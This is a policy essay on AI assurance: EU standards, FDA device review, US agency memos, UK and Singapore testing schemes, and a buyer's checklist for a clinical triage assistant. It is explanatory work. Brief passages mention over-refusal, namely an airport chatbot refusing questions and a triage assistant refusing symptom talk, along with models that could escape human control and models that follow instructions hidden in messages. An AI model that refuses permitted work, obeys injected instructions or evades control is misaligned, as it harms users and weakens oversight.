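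A committee could adapt limits from medicine and railways, where people have long experience of setting them. Nobody has comparable experience with welfare software, and a committee that chose a limit of 0.5% would be deciding how many families may wrongly lose support. The repository also has a weakness, because the companies with the most experience to report have products to sell. Somebody independent would have to check whether a suggested test is good or merely easy to pass.

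Bisconti and Galisai add that authorities would have to understand both layers. Otherwise, the AI authority and the sector authority may each assume that the other is checking something.

The 2026 amendments take a step in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards for complying with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. This should help makers of medical devices and toys, but it doesn't help with the benefits assistant, because no EU product law covers it.

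### Fundamental rights and private committees

In prEN 18228, "harm" includes interference with fundamental rights, such as reading someone's private data without consent, even if the person suffers no loss. This definition protects people in ways that an ordinary safety standard would not, but it means describing interference with rights in terms of probability and severity.

This language is a poor fit for some rights. The draft recognises absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, which nobody may ever limit. A supplier cannot sensibly set an acceptable rate for violating them. For other rights, courts usually ask whether an interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate. A low error rate does not show that an interference meets these conditions.

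Suppose the supplier's limit is 1% wrongful refusals. The assistant wrongly refuses 2.8% of eligible claimants with foreign names, who are a tenth of the total, and 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is

$$0.1\times2.8\%+0.9\times0.5\%=0.73\%$$

which is within the limit. But claimants with foreign names are more than five times as likely to be wrongly refused, and a court would want to know why. The supplier could set a separate limit for each group, which would reveal the difference, but somebody would still have to decide whether any difference is justified.

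Critics object to standards committees having a say in such matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, complained that large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and have the committees' minutes and working documents made public. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

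In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials called transparency a key principle and pointed to a code of conduct that all participants must respect. Under the same code, participants must not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent.

The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represent. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. These figures do not establish how much influence industry has, because an independent may be a consultant with industry clients, and a head count does not show who writes the text. The Commission also argued that industry has to play a central role because the work needs its expertise. Other interests have some influence. An association for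 small businesses leads the working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228, and the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but she stressed the importance of transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later, she made her request for more transparency public in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

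Finished standards are easier to access than drafts. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards despite their copyright (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says that a standard becomes part of the law only after it is cited. A tenants' association, for example, can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but it cannot follow the meetings in which experts choose the wording, when it would have the best chance of changing it.

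prEN 18228 sets no acceptable level of interference, so each supplier, rather than the committee, decides how much discrimination is tolerable. The supplier is also private and has a financial interest in the answer. A committee would at least have had to reach consensus and invite comments.

It would be better for committees to specify how suppliers should measure effects on different groups and consult the people concerned, and for public bodies to decide what is acceptable. The Act gives public bodies part of this role after the fact. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, and the courts ultimately decide what the rights mean. But EU lawmakers have not set a limit on how many eligible tenants a benefits assistant may refuse, and the supplier needs that limit before it can start testing.

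### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model the assistant might run on. The Commission's request for standards doesn't cover the duties on these models, although the JRC wants the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain them. Their developers can instead follow a code of practice published in 2025.

The code's chapter on safety applies to the most advanced models. A developer has to examine whether its model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape human control. The developer tests the model, compares the results with criteria it has set for acceptable risk, adds safeguards where necessary and reports to the Commission's AI Office. Developers can show that they meet their duties by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but there is no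 CE mark, and the European Union confirms that codes do not bring a presumption of conformity.

The code mainly concerns what a model can do and what could go wrong on a large scale. Developers have to consider how people might use the model, including the tools it can reach and how many users it will have. They do not have to check whether the model is accurate enough to assess rent-support claims in one city. This is reasonable, because a developer cannot know every product that others will build with the model.

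The AI Office supervises the models. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a model's developer, or a company in the same group, builds on that model. If the assistant's supplier uses somebody else's model, the national authority supervises the assistant.

A new version of the model could therefore pass every test under the code while the assistant's wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 90 per 10,000 claims. The model's developer would have no reason to notice. The assistant's supplier would have to test the new version on claims and decide whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

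## How regulators outside the EU judge particular systems

Most suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess their own systems, using harmonised standards as a guide. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore have worked harder to get evidence about individual systems, or at least to find people who can produce it.

| Approach | Who judges | On what evidence | Against what limit |
|---|---|---|---|
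| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Tests of a named device for a stated use | For most devices, a comparison with one already on the market |
| US federal agencies | The agency that uses the system | Its own tests and impact assessment | The risk that a named official accepts |
| UK assurance roadmap | An outside firm that the client hires | Whatever the client lets the firm see | None in the roadmap |
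| Singapore's pilot | The deployer, with an outside tester | Tests of the deployer's own application | The deployer's own |

If the hospital that wants the triage tool belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a federal agency that treats former members of the armed forces, both American approaches would probably apply. The FDA would have to authorise the tool before the supplier could sell it, and the VA would have to assess its own use of the tool.

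### One device, from application to use

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It authorised most of them through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk devices. Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market in its intended use, technology and test performance.

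This limit is relative, like the European railway rule for new signalling, so a manufacturer has less to prove if it can compare its device with a mediocre one.

A new type of device can take a route called De Novo if there is no existing device to compare it to. Delivery Date AI, software that estimates from medical images when a woman will give birth, took this route. The device record in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* describes a narrow use. The software covers pregnancies with one baby and does not identify complications or pregnancies at risk. Health professionals use it in clinical settings alongside the standard ways of estimating how far along a pregnancy is. It can help patients who have no reliable due date, for example because their cycles are irregular.

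The manufacturer must test the software on the intended patients, under the conditions in which clinicians will use it, and with independent data. The manufacturer must also state its performance goals, justify the number of patients in the test, and compare the predictions with known delivery dates.

The record suggests a Bland-Altman plot for this comparison, which shows how far two measurements disagree. Say the predictions are half a day late on average and the errors have a standard deviation of 6 days (both numbers are invented). If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within

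$$0.5\pm1.96\times6$$

or between 11.3 days early and 12.3 days late. An average error of half a day would look excellent in a brochure, but a doctor who is deciding whether to induce labour needs to know the range.

A clinic that buys the software therefore knows which device the FDA reviewed and for which patients, and that the FDA found the results good enough. The clinic still has to check that its own patients and equipment resemble those in the study, and that nobody uses the software for twins.

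### What recognised standards add

The FDA "recognises" some consensus standards, which means it has formally found them suitable for manufacturers to cite. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) quotes the law that allows a manufacturer to meet a requirement for its application by declaring that it conforms to a recognised standard.

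This saves work because the manufacturer does not have to invent a test method and the FDA does not have to evaluate an unfamiliar one. 24x7's *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515*, an article about a cybersecurity document for AI devices, explains that recognition doesn't automatically make a standard compulsory. Matt Williams, of the association that published the document, says that following recognised standards "helps show the FDA" that devices are safe and effective.

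If the triage supplier declares conformity with a cybersecurity standard, the FDA has a reason to believe that the supplier considered likely cyberattacks, but the declaration contains nothing about how many heart attacks the tool misses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has a separate appendix on validating performance. In the draft, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers include supporting documents even when they declare conformity.

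### Updates within agreed limits

A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to the FDA. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. This avoids repeated applications for a device that changes significantly every few months. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

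A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The triage supplier might fill them in like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the tool every three months on new notes from adult patients |
| The method for developing, testing and releasing them | Test each version on 3,000 urgent cases that the developers have never seen, and release it only if it misses at most one |
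| An assessment of their impact | More false alarms could slow the nurses down, so the supplier also limits those |

A version that misses one of 3,000 test cases has a 95% upper limit of about 0.16% on its miss rate, which is within the 0.2% that the hospital tolerates. If a new version misses four, the supplier cannot release it under the plan. The supplier also needs new test cases regularly, or it will start adjusting the tool to the test.

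*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that some changes still need a new application. If the supplier wanted its tool to assess children as well, the old plan would help little because the plan's test cases were all adults.

The EU's AI Act also lets suppliers make changes without a new assessment if they planned them in the first one, but for most high-risk systems no outsider approves the plan. The FDA's version is stricter, though few manufacturers seem to use it. *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, quotes research that found low uptake among devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. The researchers could not identify the reasons.

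### Authorised, but seldom tried on patients' outcomes

A device can pass the FDA's review even if no one has shown that patients do better with it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published papers for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, in which researchers plan the study first and then follow patients. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

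These counts leave out any test results that manufacturers gave the FDA but never published. Software that sharpens X-rays also doesn't need a mortality trial. The lack of one matters more for a triage tool, which could recognise emergencies accurately and still save no one if nurses ignore it or no doctor is free.

The FDA also learns less about devices once hospitals are using them. The American Hospital Association told the agency that gaps remain in the monitoring of devices in real clinical settings, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The association wants the system for reporting harmful events to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

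The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, so the supplier of a triage tool built on a language model may have no similar device to compare it with. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

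### Federal agencies as their own judges

Once the tool is on the market, the VA has to follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, people's health, rights or access to housing. AI that diagnoses patients or assesses their risk is presumed to be high-impact.

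Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the expected real-world results. If the supplier refuses to share its model or code, the agency can send the system queries and check the answers, or give the supplier test cases and ask for the results.

The agency also writes an impact assessment, which compares the system with how staff work now and covers its data, costs and possible harms. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system looks for gaps. An official then signs to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who use it and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human.

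Vought gives no number for acceptable risk. But the official who signs works for the organisation that treats the patients, whereas the managers who accept residual risk under ISO/IEC 42001 work for the supplier. A VA official can therefore know such things as how many nurses are on duty at night. The arrangement is less independent than FDA review, though, because the reviewer and the official both belong to an agency that may badly want the tool.

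In a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, Vought recommends that agencies keep the rights to their data and not let suppliers train commercial products on it without permission. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract terms for language models. Those principles concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality rather than safety, and the December memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

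### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the AI inventories that agencies must publish.

The VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. Some agencies apparently acted because of the deadline, but a completed field doesn't show that the test behind it was adequate.

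NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, among others, had not published an update. Homeland Security uses one of the most controversial systems, an app that identifies people by comparing their photographs with a database.

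Other agencies reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy had listed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as high-impact, then decided they were not. This may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone. But the agency made the decision itself, and the minimum practices no longer applied to those uses.

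The words "principal basis" leave a lot of room for such decisions. The memo presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the agency's decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category.

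Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and staff read only the top 50 applications. The tool supports the staff's choice among those 50, but its ranking alone eliminates the other 950. An agency that asks only who makes the final choice will overlook those 950 applicants.

The memo also exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment of the particular system and its context. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. FedScoop found one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

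### The UK starts with the auditors

The British government has concentrated on the people who check AI. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, considers three ways to improve the quality of outside checks:

- certifying or registering the people who do them
- certifying their processes, such as a firm's method for a bias audit
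- accrediting the firms

DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap, but says its approach could complement such a scheme if one emerged.

It chose to begin with people, mainly because it considers the market too young for accrediting firms or certifying processes. There are few standards to accredit firms against, and those are narrow. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating cybersecurity products, certification takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have opted out because of the cost. Firms also combine their methods differently for each client, and would find it harder to change a certified method as practice improves.

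DSIT adds that certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. Suppose the triage tool misses 2 in 1,000 urgent cases among both men and women, but gives false alarms for 10% of men and 20% of women. An audit of missed urgent cases would find no difference between the sexes, but an audit of false alarms would find a large one. Certifying either method would make its result look more settled than it is, whereas a well-trained auditor would report both results.

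DSIT also says that auditors often cannot get the information they need, because clients worry about confidential data or have never recorded what the auditor asks for. Training auditors does little about this. The roadmap does not oblige suppliers to hire an auditor, or to withdraw a tool that the auditor considers dangerous.

According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is working on the first steps: a code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a map of the information that different checks require. DSIT has also set aside £11 million for new ways to check highly capable AI.

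### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore started with applications that people were already using. In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes a testing framework called AI Verify. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

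The rules excluded checks of company processes. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of users.

Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Accuracy and robustness were the most common choices, followed by compliance with the rules of the field and content safety. The makers of a tool for screening job candidates compared its results by sex and race. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Off-the-shelf benchmarks were of little use for such questions, and only five of the 17 tests included one.

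The most common problem was finding or generating suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 participants found difficult. Five had problems with confidentiality or security, and four had trouble getting enough time from experts. In three cases, the application's answers to the same input varied so much that the testers struggled to get consistent results.

Testers often score a summary for "faithfulness" to its source, but even this familiar measure could mislead because it has more than one version. One version requires the source to support every statement in the summary, while another requires only that the source contradict none of them. A summary that invents a penicillin allergy fails the first test but passes the second if the patient's notes do not mention allergies.

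Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is too few to detect rare failures. One contributor to the AI Verify Foundation report, a co-founder of a testing firm, writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. This is wrong. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent trials is

$$1-0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx63\%$$

and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. If a specialist can make this mistake in a report on good practice, a hospital should check its tester's arithmetic.

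### A hospital's report summariser

One of the 17 applications resembles the triage tool. Changi General Hospital built a system that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should come back. The hospital hoped to eventually use it without a person checking every summary.

The consulting firm SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports that the hospital's experts had labelled with the right answers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). The firm checked the facts and the recommendation separately. It also turned the medical guidelines into a small conventional program to work out which recommendation should follow from the extracted facts.

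The system sometimes gave the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. For example, it might miscount a patient's polyps when one large polyp is already enough to justify an early follow-up. A test of the final recommendation alone would have counted this case as a success, but the same miscount could delay follow-up by years for a patient with no large polyp.

The work took only about 30 hours. However, the participants concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as a target. Even if the system had made no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate would have been about 3% with 100 reports, compared with 0.3% with 1,000.

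The results of the 17 tests are confidential, and IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see them. This was probably necessary to get companies to take part. The pilot is a good source on how to test an application, but it does not show whether the tested applications are safe.

### From the pilot to accreditation

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent "sandbox", which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Each project lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

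Participants in the pilot also asked for standards, so that two testers of the same system would reach the same outcome (AI Verify Foundation, *What's next?*). IMDA published voluntary testing guidelines in January 2026. In April, after the pilot had tested particular systems, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on methods for testing generative AI that is meant to make such tests comparable. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says it will cover benchmarks and red teaming.

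The AI Verify Foundation planned to start accrediting testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later updates or differences in deployment. The organisation that buys the system remains responsible for accepting the risk.

### The price of judging case by case

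The VA hospital would get the most evidence of any buyer here, because the FDA reviews the product and the VA must test its own use of the product. A private hospital could buy the same tool, but OMB's memo would not require it to test anything. Of the four approaches, only the FDA's lets an outside reviewer keep a product off the market, and it covers only medical devices.

Coverage is uneven even within medicine. Some large teaching hospitals develop AI models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for these models rather than leave them unregulated or treat them as commercial devices (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

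Review also takes time, and delay can cost lives too. Suppose an updated triage tool would catch 10 more emergencies a month across all the hospitals that use it, and a review takes six months. Each good update then arrives 60 emergencies late. If 5% of updates are bad, and the review stops every bad one, it does more good than harm only if a bad update would have caused more than

$$\frac{0.95\times60}{0.05}=1{,}140$$

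missed emergencies before somebody noticed. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation counts every missed emergency equally.) Hospitals that monitor their tools closely would notice a bad update sooner, which weakens the case for a long review. A change control plan helps from the other side, by letting good updates through faster.

All four approaches depend on scarce experts. British firms struggle to find people who understand all of machine learning, law and AI governance. In Singapore, the testers needed doctors to label the reports, but the doctors had little time. A standard can spare these experts some work, but someone who knows emergency medicine still has to look at the triage tool's mistakes and decide whether the hospital can accept them.

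## What evidence a buyer should ask for

Few buyers have a regulator like the FDA to examine a product for them, so most have to get the evidence from the supplier or collect it themselves. Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant that reads patients' messages and recommends who needs a doctor at once. The clinic handles 100,000 cases a year, of which about 2,000 are emergencies. (The clinic, the assistant and all their numbers are invented.)

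### Ten requests, with weak and strong answers

The clinic should ask in roughly this order because it needs to know the intended use before it can choose test cases, and it needs to have set a limit before it can judge a result fairly.

| Ask for | Reason | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | A test counts only if it covers the same use | "Supports clinical teams" | Ranks written messages from adults. Not for children, pregnant patients or phone calls |
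| Exact version and configuration | An update or a new instruction can change the results | "Our latest model" | Version 4.1, with the language model it runs on, its instructions, settings and connected tools |
| Hazards of this use | Testers rarely find faults they are not looking for | "AI can make mistakes" | It may miss a stroke that the patient describes as tiredness, or raise so many false alarms that nurses ignore them |
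| Acceptance criteria, agreed before testing | Otherwise the supplier can pick a limit that its product meets | "High accuracy" | Misses fewer than 1 emergency in 200, with 95% confidence, and raises false alarms for at most 10% of other patients |
| Tests on the clinic's own kind of cases | Other clinics may have different patients | "98% on a medical benchmark" | 2 misses among 1,260 past emergencies from this clinic, which supports a rate below 1 in 200 |
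| Results for affected groups | A good average can hide a dangerous result for a few | "We checked for bias" | Misses and case numbers by age, sex and language, including groups too small to judge |
| A test of the whole workflow | Nurses may trust a wrong recommendation | "A nurse is always in the loop" | Nurses caught 35 of 50 errors that testers had planted among ordinary cases |
| Known failures | Staff can work around a fault they know about | "None" | A dated list of faults and repairs, and of functions that nobody has tested |
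| Who tested, and with what access | The tester may depend on the supplier or may not have seen enough | "Independently validated" | The tester's name, who paid, what the tester could see and who could edit the report |
| Monitoring, notices, and the right to retest or stop | Evidence goes out of date | "We improve continuously" | 30 days' notice of changes, 2 days' notice of serious incidents at any customer, and the right to keep the old version or cancel |

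Evidence can be strong even when it reveals a weakness. For example, if it shows that nurses catch 35 of 50 errors, the clinic can plan for the errors they miss.

The configuration matters even more if the assistant can act as well as advise. An assistant that books appointments could book a stroke patient for next week before a nurse sees the message. The clinic should ask the provider for a list of everything the assistant can do, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider making this list a provider's basic task.

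For known failures, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to publish which functions their tests cover, which interactions are still untested, and a schedule for testing them. For example, a supplier that has never tested messages with photographs could say so, and a clinic using the system could then switch photographs off.

Suppliers often send a lot of evidence, and Buscemi and colleagues offer a way to sort it. They separate controls, such as policies and documents, from tests of how something behaves. They also record whether each check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. A thick folder of process controls may contain no tests of the final product. They list manual override as a control, and an assessor checks it by confirming that a person can take over from the system. The clinic also needs a test of how often its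 nurses would do so.

A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the tester had limited access to the system. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes a test of an insurer's chatbot in Singapore in which the insurer withheld details of some safeguards from the outside tester. The tester could still see whether the chatbot gave bad answers, but could not target the weak points of those safeguards.

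In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup that certifies AI agents, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The response gives a useful list of changes that call for a new check, including a new model version, different instructions or safeguards, new permissions, a different group of customers and a serious incident. The buyer makes some of these changes. If the clinic starts accepting children or removes a nurse from the night shift, its old test results may no longer hold, even though the supplier has changed nothing.

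### One purchase in numbers

The supplier reports that it ran the assistant on 3,000 ordinary past cases from similar clinics without missing an emergency. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. At 100,000 cases a year, the assistant could still miss up to 100 emergencies annually. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the clinic can't determine it from this test.

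Whether 100 missed emergencies a year is acceptable depends partly on how many the clinic's staff miss now. If an audit shows that they miss 300, even the worst case would be a large improvement. If they miss 30, the assistant could more than triple the number, and the clinic would have to find out how much harm each miss does. If 1 in 20 leads to death or lasting injury, 100 misses would mean about five such patients a year.

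The nurses' check could reduce the number of missed emergencies. The nurses caught 70% of the 50 planted errors, but with so few errors in the test, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If the assistant missed 100 emergencies, the nurses could therefore miss between 19 and 44 of them. The clinic still could not tell whether it would miss fewer than the 30 it misses today.

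The problem is the choice of test cases. If 2% of cases are emergencies, only about 60 of the supplier's 3,000 cases could have tested whether the assistant misses emergencies. Finding no misses in 60 emergencies supports a miss rate of no more than about 5%, which would be up to 100 of the clinic's 2,000 emergencies a year.

The clinic should therefore test on past emergencies. It decides that the assistant may miss at most 10 a year, or 1 in 200, before any nurse checks its work. To support that limit it needs

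$$\frac{3}{0.005}=600$$

emergencies without a miss. A fifth as many cases would support a limit ten times lower.

A good assistant could easily fail this test. One that misses only 1 emergency in 1,000 has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 600. With 1,260 emergencies, the clinic can allow two misses and still support the same limit on the miss rate, and the good assistant will pass about 87% of the time. The clinic also needs ordinary cases, because an assistant that called every patient an emergency would never miss one. The supplier's 3,000 cases are useful here if the supplier counted the false alarms.

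Suppose the assistant misses two of the 1,260 emergencies and passes, but both patients were among the 90 who needed an interpreter. If the misses had fallen at random, this would happen only about once in 200 times. The clinic would do well to send messages from patients who need an interpreter straight to a nurse and add this exclusion to the intended use. It should not rely heavily on the perfect score for everyone else, because it chose the exclusion after seeing the results. Testing on a fresh set of cases would show whether that score holds up.

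### How to use a certificate

If the supplier shows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the clinic should check that the scope covers the assistant and that the certificate is still valid. It should then ask for the records that the certificate implies exist for this product:

- the latest risk assessment and the version it covers
- the plan for treating those risks, with the name of the manager who accepted what remained
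- the assessment of how the assistant could affect patients
- recent failures and what the supplier did about their causes

A supplier that runs its management system properly can find these records in an afternoon. If it has no risk assessment for the assistant, either the certificate does not cover the product or the supplier has not followed its own rules. The supplier may have good reasons not to hand over copies, but it can show the records on a screen or have its auditor confirm what they contain.

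The clinic can use the certificate as a list of documents to request, but not as a substitute for any of the tests. Even AIUC, which earns money from certification, told the Financial Stability Board that certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is under control.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn many of the ten requests into contract terms. The Commission created them for public bodies and calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. A public clinic could attach them to its contract.

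The supplier would have to test the assistant before delivery against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and in the clinic's own environment if the clinic asked. It would also have to identify the assistant's version, state its accuracy for particular groups of people, and hand over signed and dated test reports. Staff must be able to override the assistant or stop it safely, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

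The clinic could audit the supplier once a year or for any substantial modification, and publish the conclusions. It would pay its own auditor. It would also pay the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit found that the supplier had failed to meet its obligations.

The annex on accuracy is blank except for an instruction that the parties describe the required levels, which is unavoidable in a form meant for everything from exam software to border control. But the clauses let the supplier judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, so a clinic that writes "high accuracy" in the annex loses its best protection. The clinic should write down its limit of 1 missed emergency in 200, the kind of cases to test and the number of misses it will allow.

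The clinic would also have to add other terms. The supplier must send updated risk documents without delay, but no clause gives the clinic advance notice of every update or the right to keep the old version. The clauses also don't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the nurses catch.

Procurement scholars have found the EU's model AI clauses hard to apply. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the official commentary gives little guidance on putting them into practice. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a light version for AI that is not high-risk. A guide from the Oregon State Bar says even this version may be overkill in many cases, such as buying software that drafts marketing content for staff to check.

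Australia's government published its own model clauses in March 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* describes them as relevant to private buyers too.

Contract clauses mostly bind the supplier, and a buyer can easily forget to check its own practices. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* is a checklist that covers whether the customer's contracts contain audit requirements, whether anyone examines how employees use the AI tools, and whether somebody follows up each audit finding until it is closed. In the clinic, usage logs might show that nurses accept most recommendations within two seconds, which would be a reason to repeat the test with planted errors.

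### AIUC-1, a certificate that requires tests of the agent

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires somebody to run the product. Under the July 2026 text that AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board, outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for:

- harmful outputs
- outputs outside its intended scope
- invented statements
- unauthorised use of its tools
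- other serious risks in the agent's own list of risks

Accredited auditors check the supplier's safeguards, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate.

A certified triage assistant would come with much more relevant evidence than a certified management system, but the clinic would still have to read the test reports. The text gives "healthcare advice" as an example of an output that an agent should not produce. That makes sense for a shop's chatbot, but a triage assistant that refused to discuss symptoms would be useless. The clinic should ask whether missed emergencies are on the assistant's list of risks, how many emergency cases the testers used, and how many of those the assistant missed.

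The text contains no numerical pass mark. It does mention a number in its rules on changes, where it gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. For a triage assistant, this would be far too lax. If the share of emergencies it recognises falls from 99.9% to 99%, performance has changed by less than 1%, but the clinic's missed emergencies rise from 2 to 20 a year. (A change of model needs approval in any case, but the approval comes from the supplier's own staff.)

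The certificate's independence is also open to question. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the supplier chooses both its auditor and the agent to be certified. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

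Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the AIUC team also works with the client to assess gaps before the audit. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, are not allowed to advise their clients on AI management.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a fair point about failures that lead to claims. But a patient who never learns that an assistant delayed her treatment will not make a claim, so AIUC will not lose money on that failure.

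The certificate is gaining support anyway. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in offering it, and in November the finance software company BlackLine announced that it had been certified, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

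### System cards and embedded evaluators

If the assistant runs on another company's language model, the supplier may send the clinic that model's system card, the developer's report on its own tests of the model. A card can help the clinic find hazards. If the developer reports that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in messages, the clinic should test the assistant with such messages.

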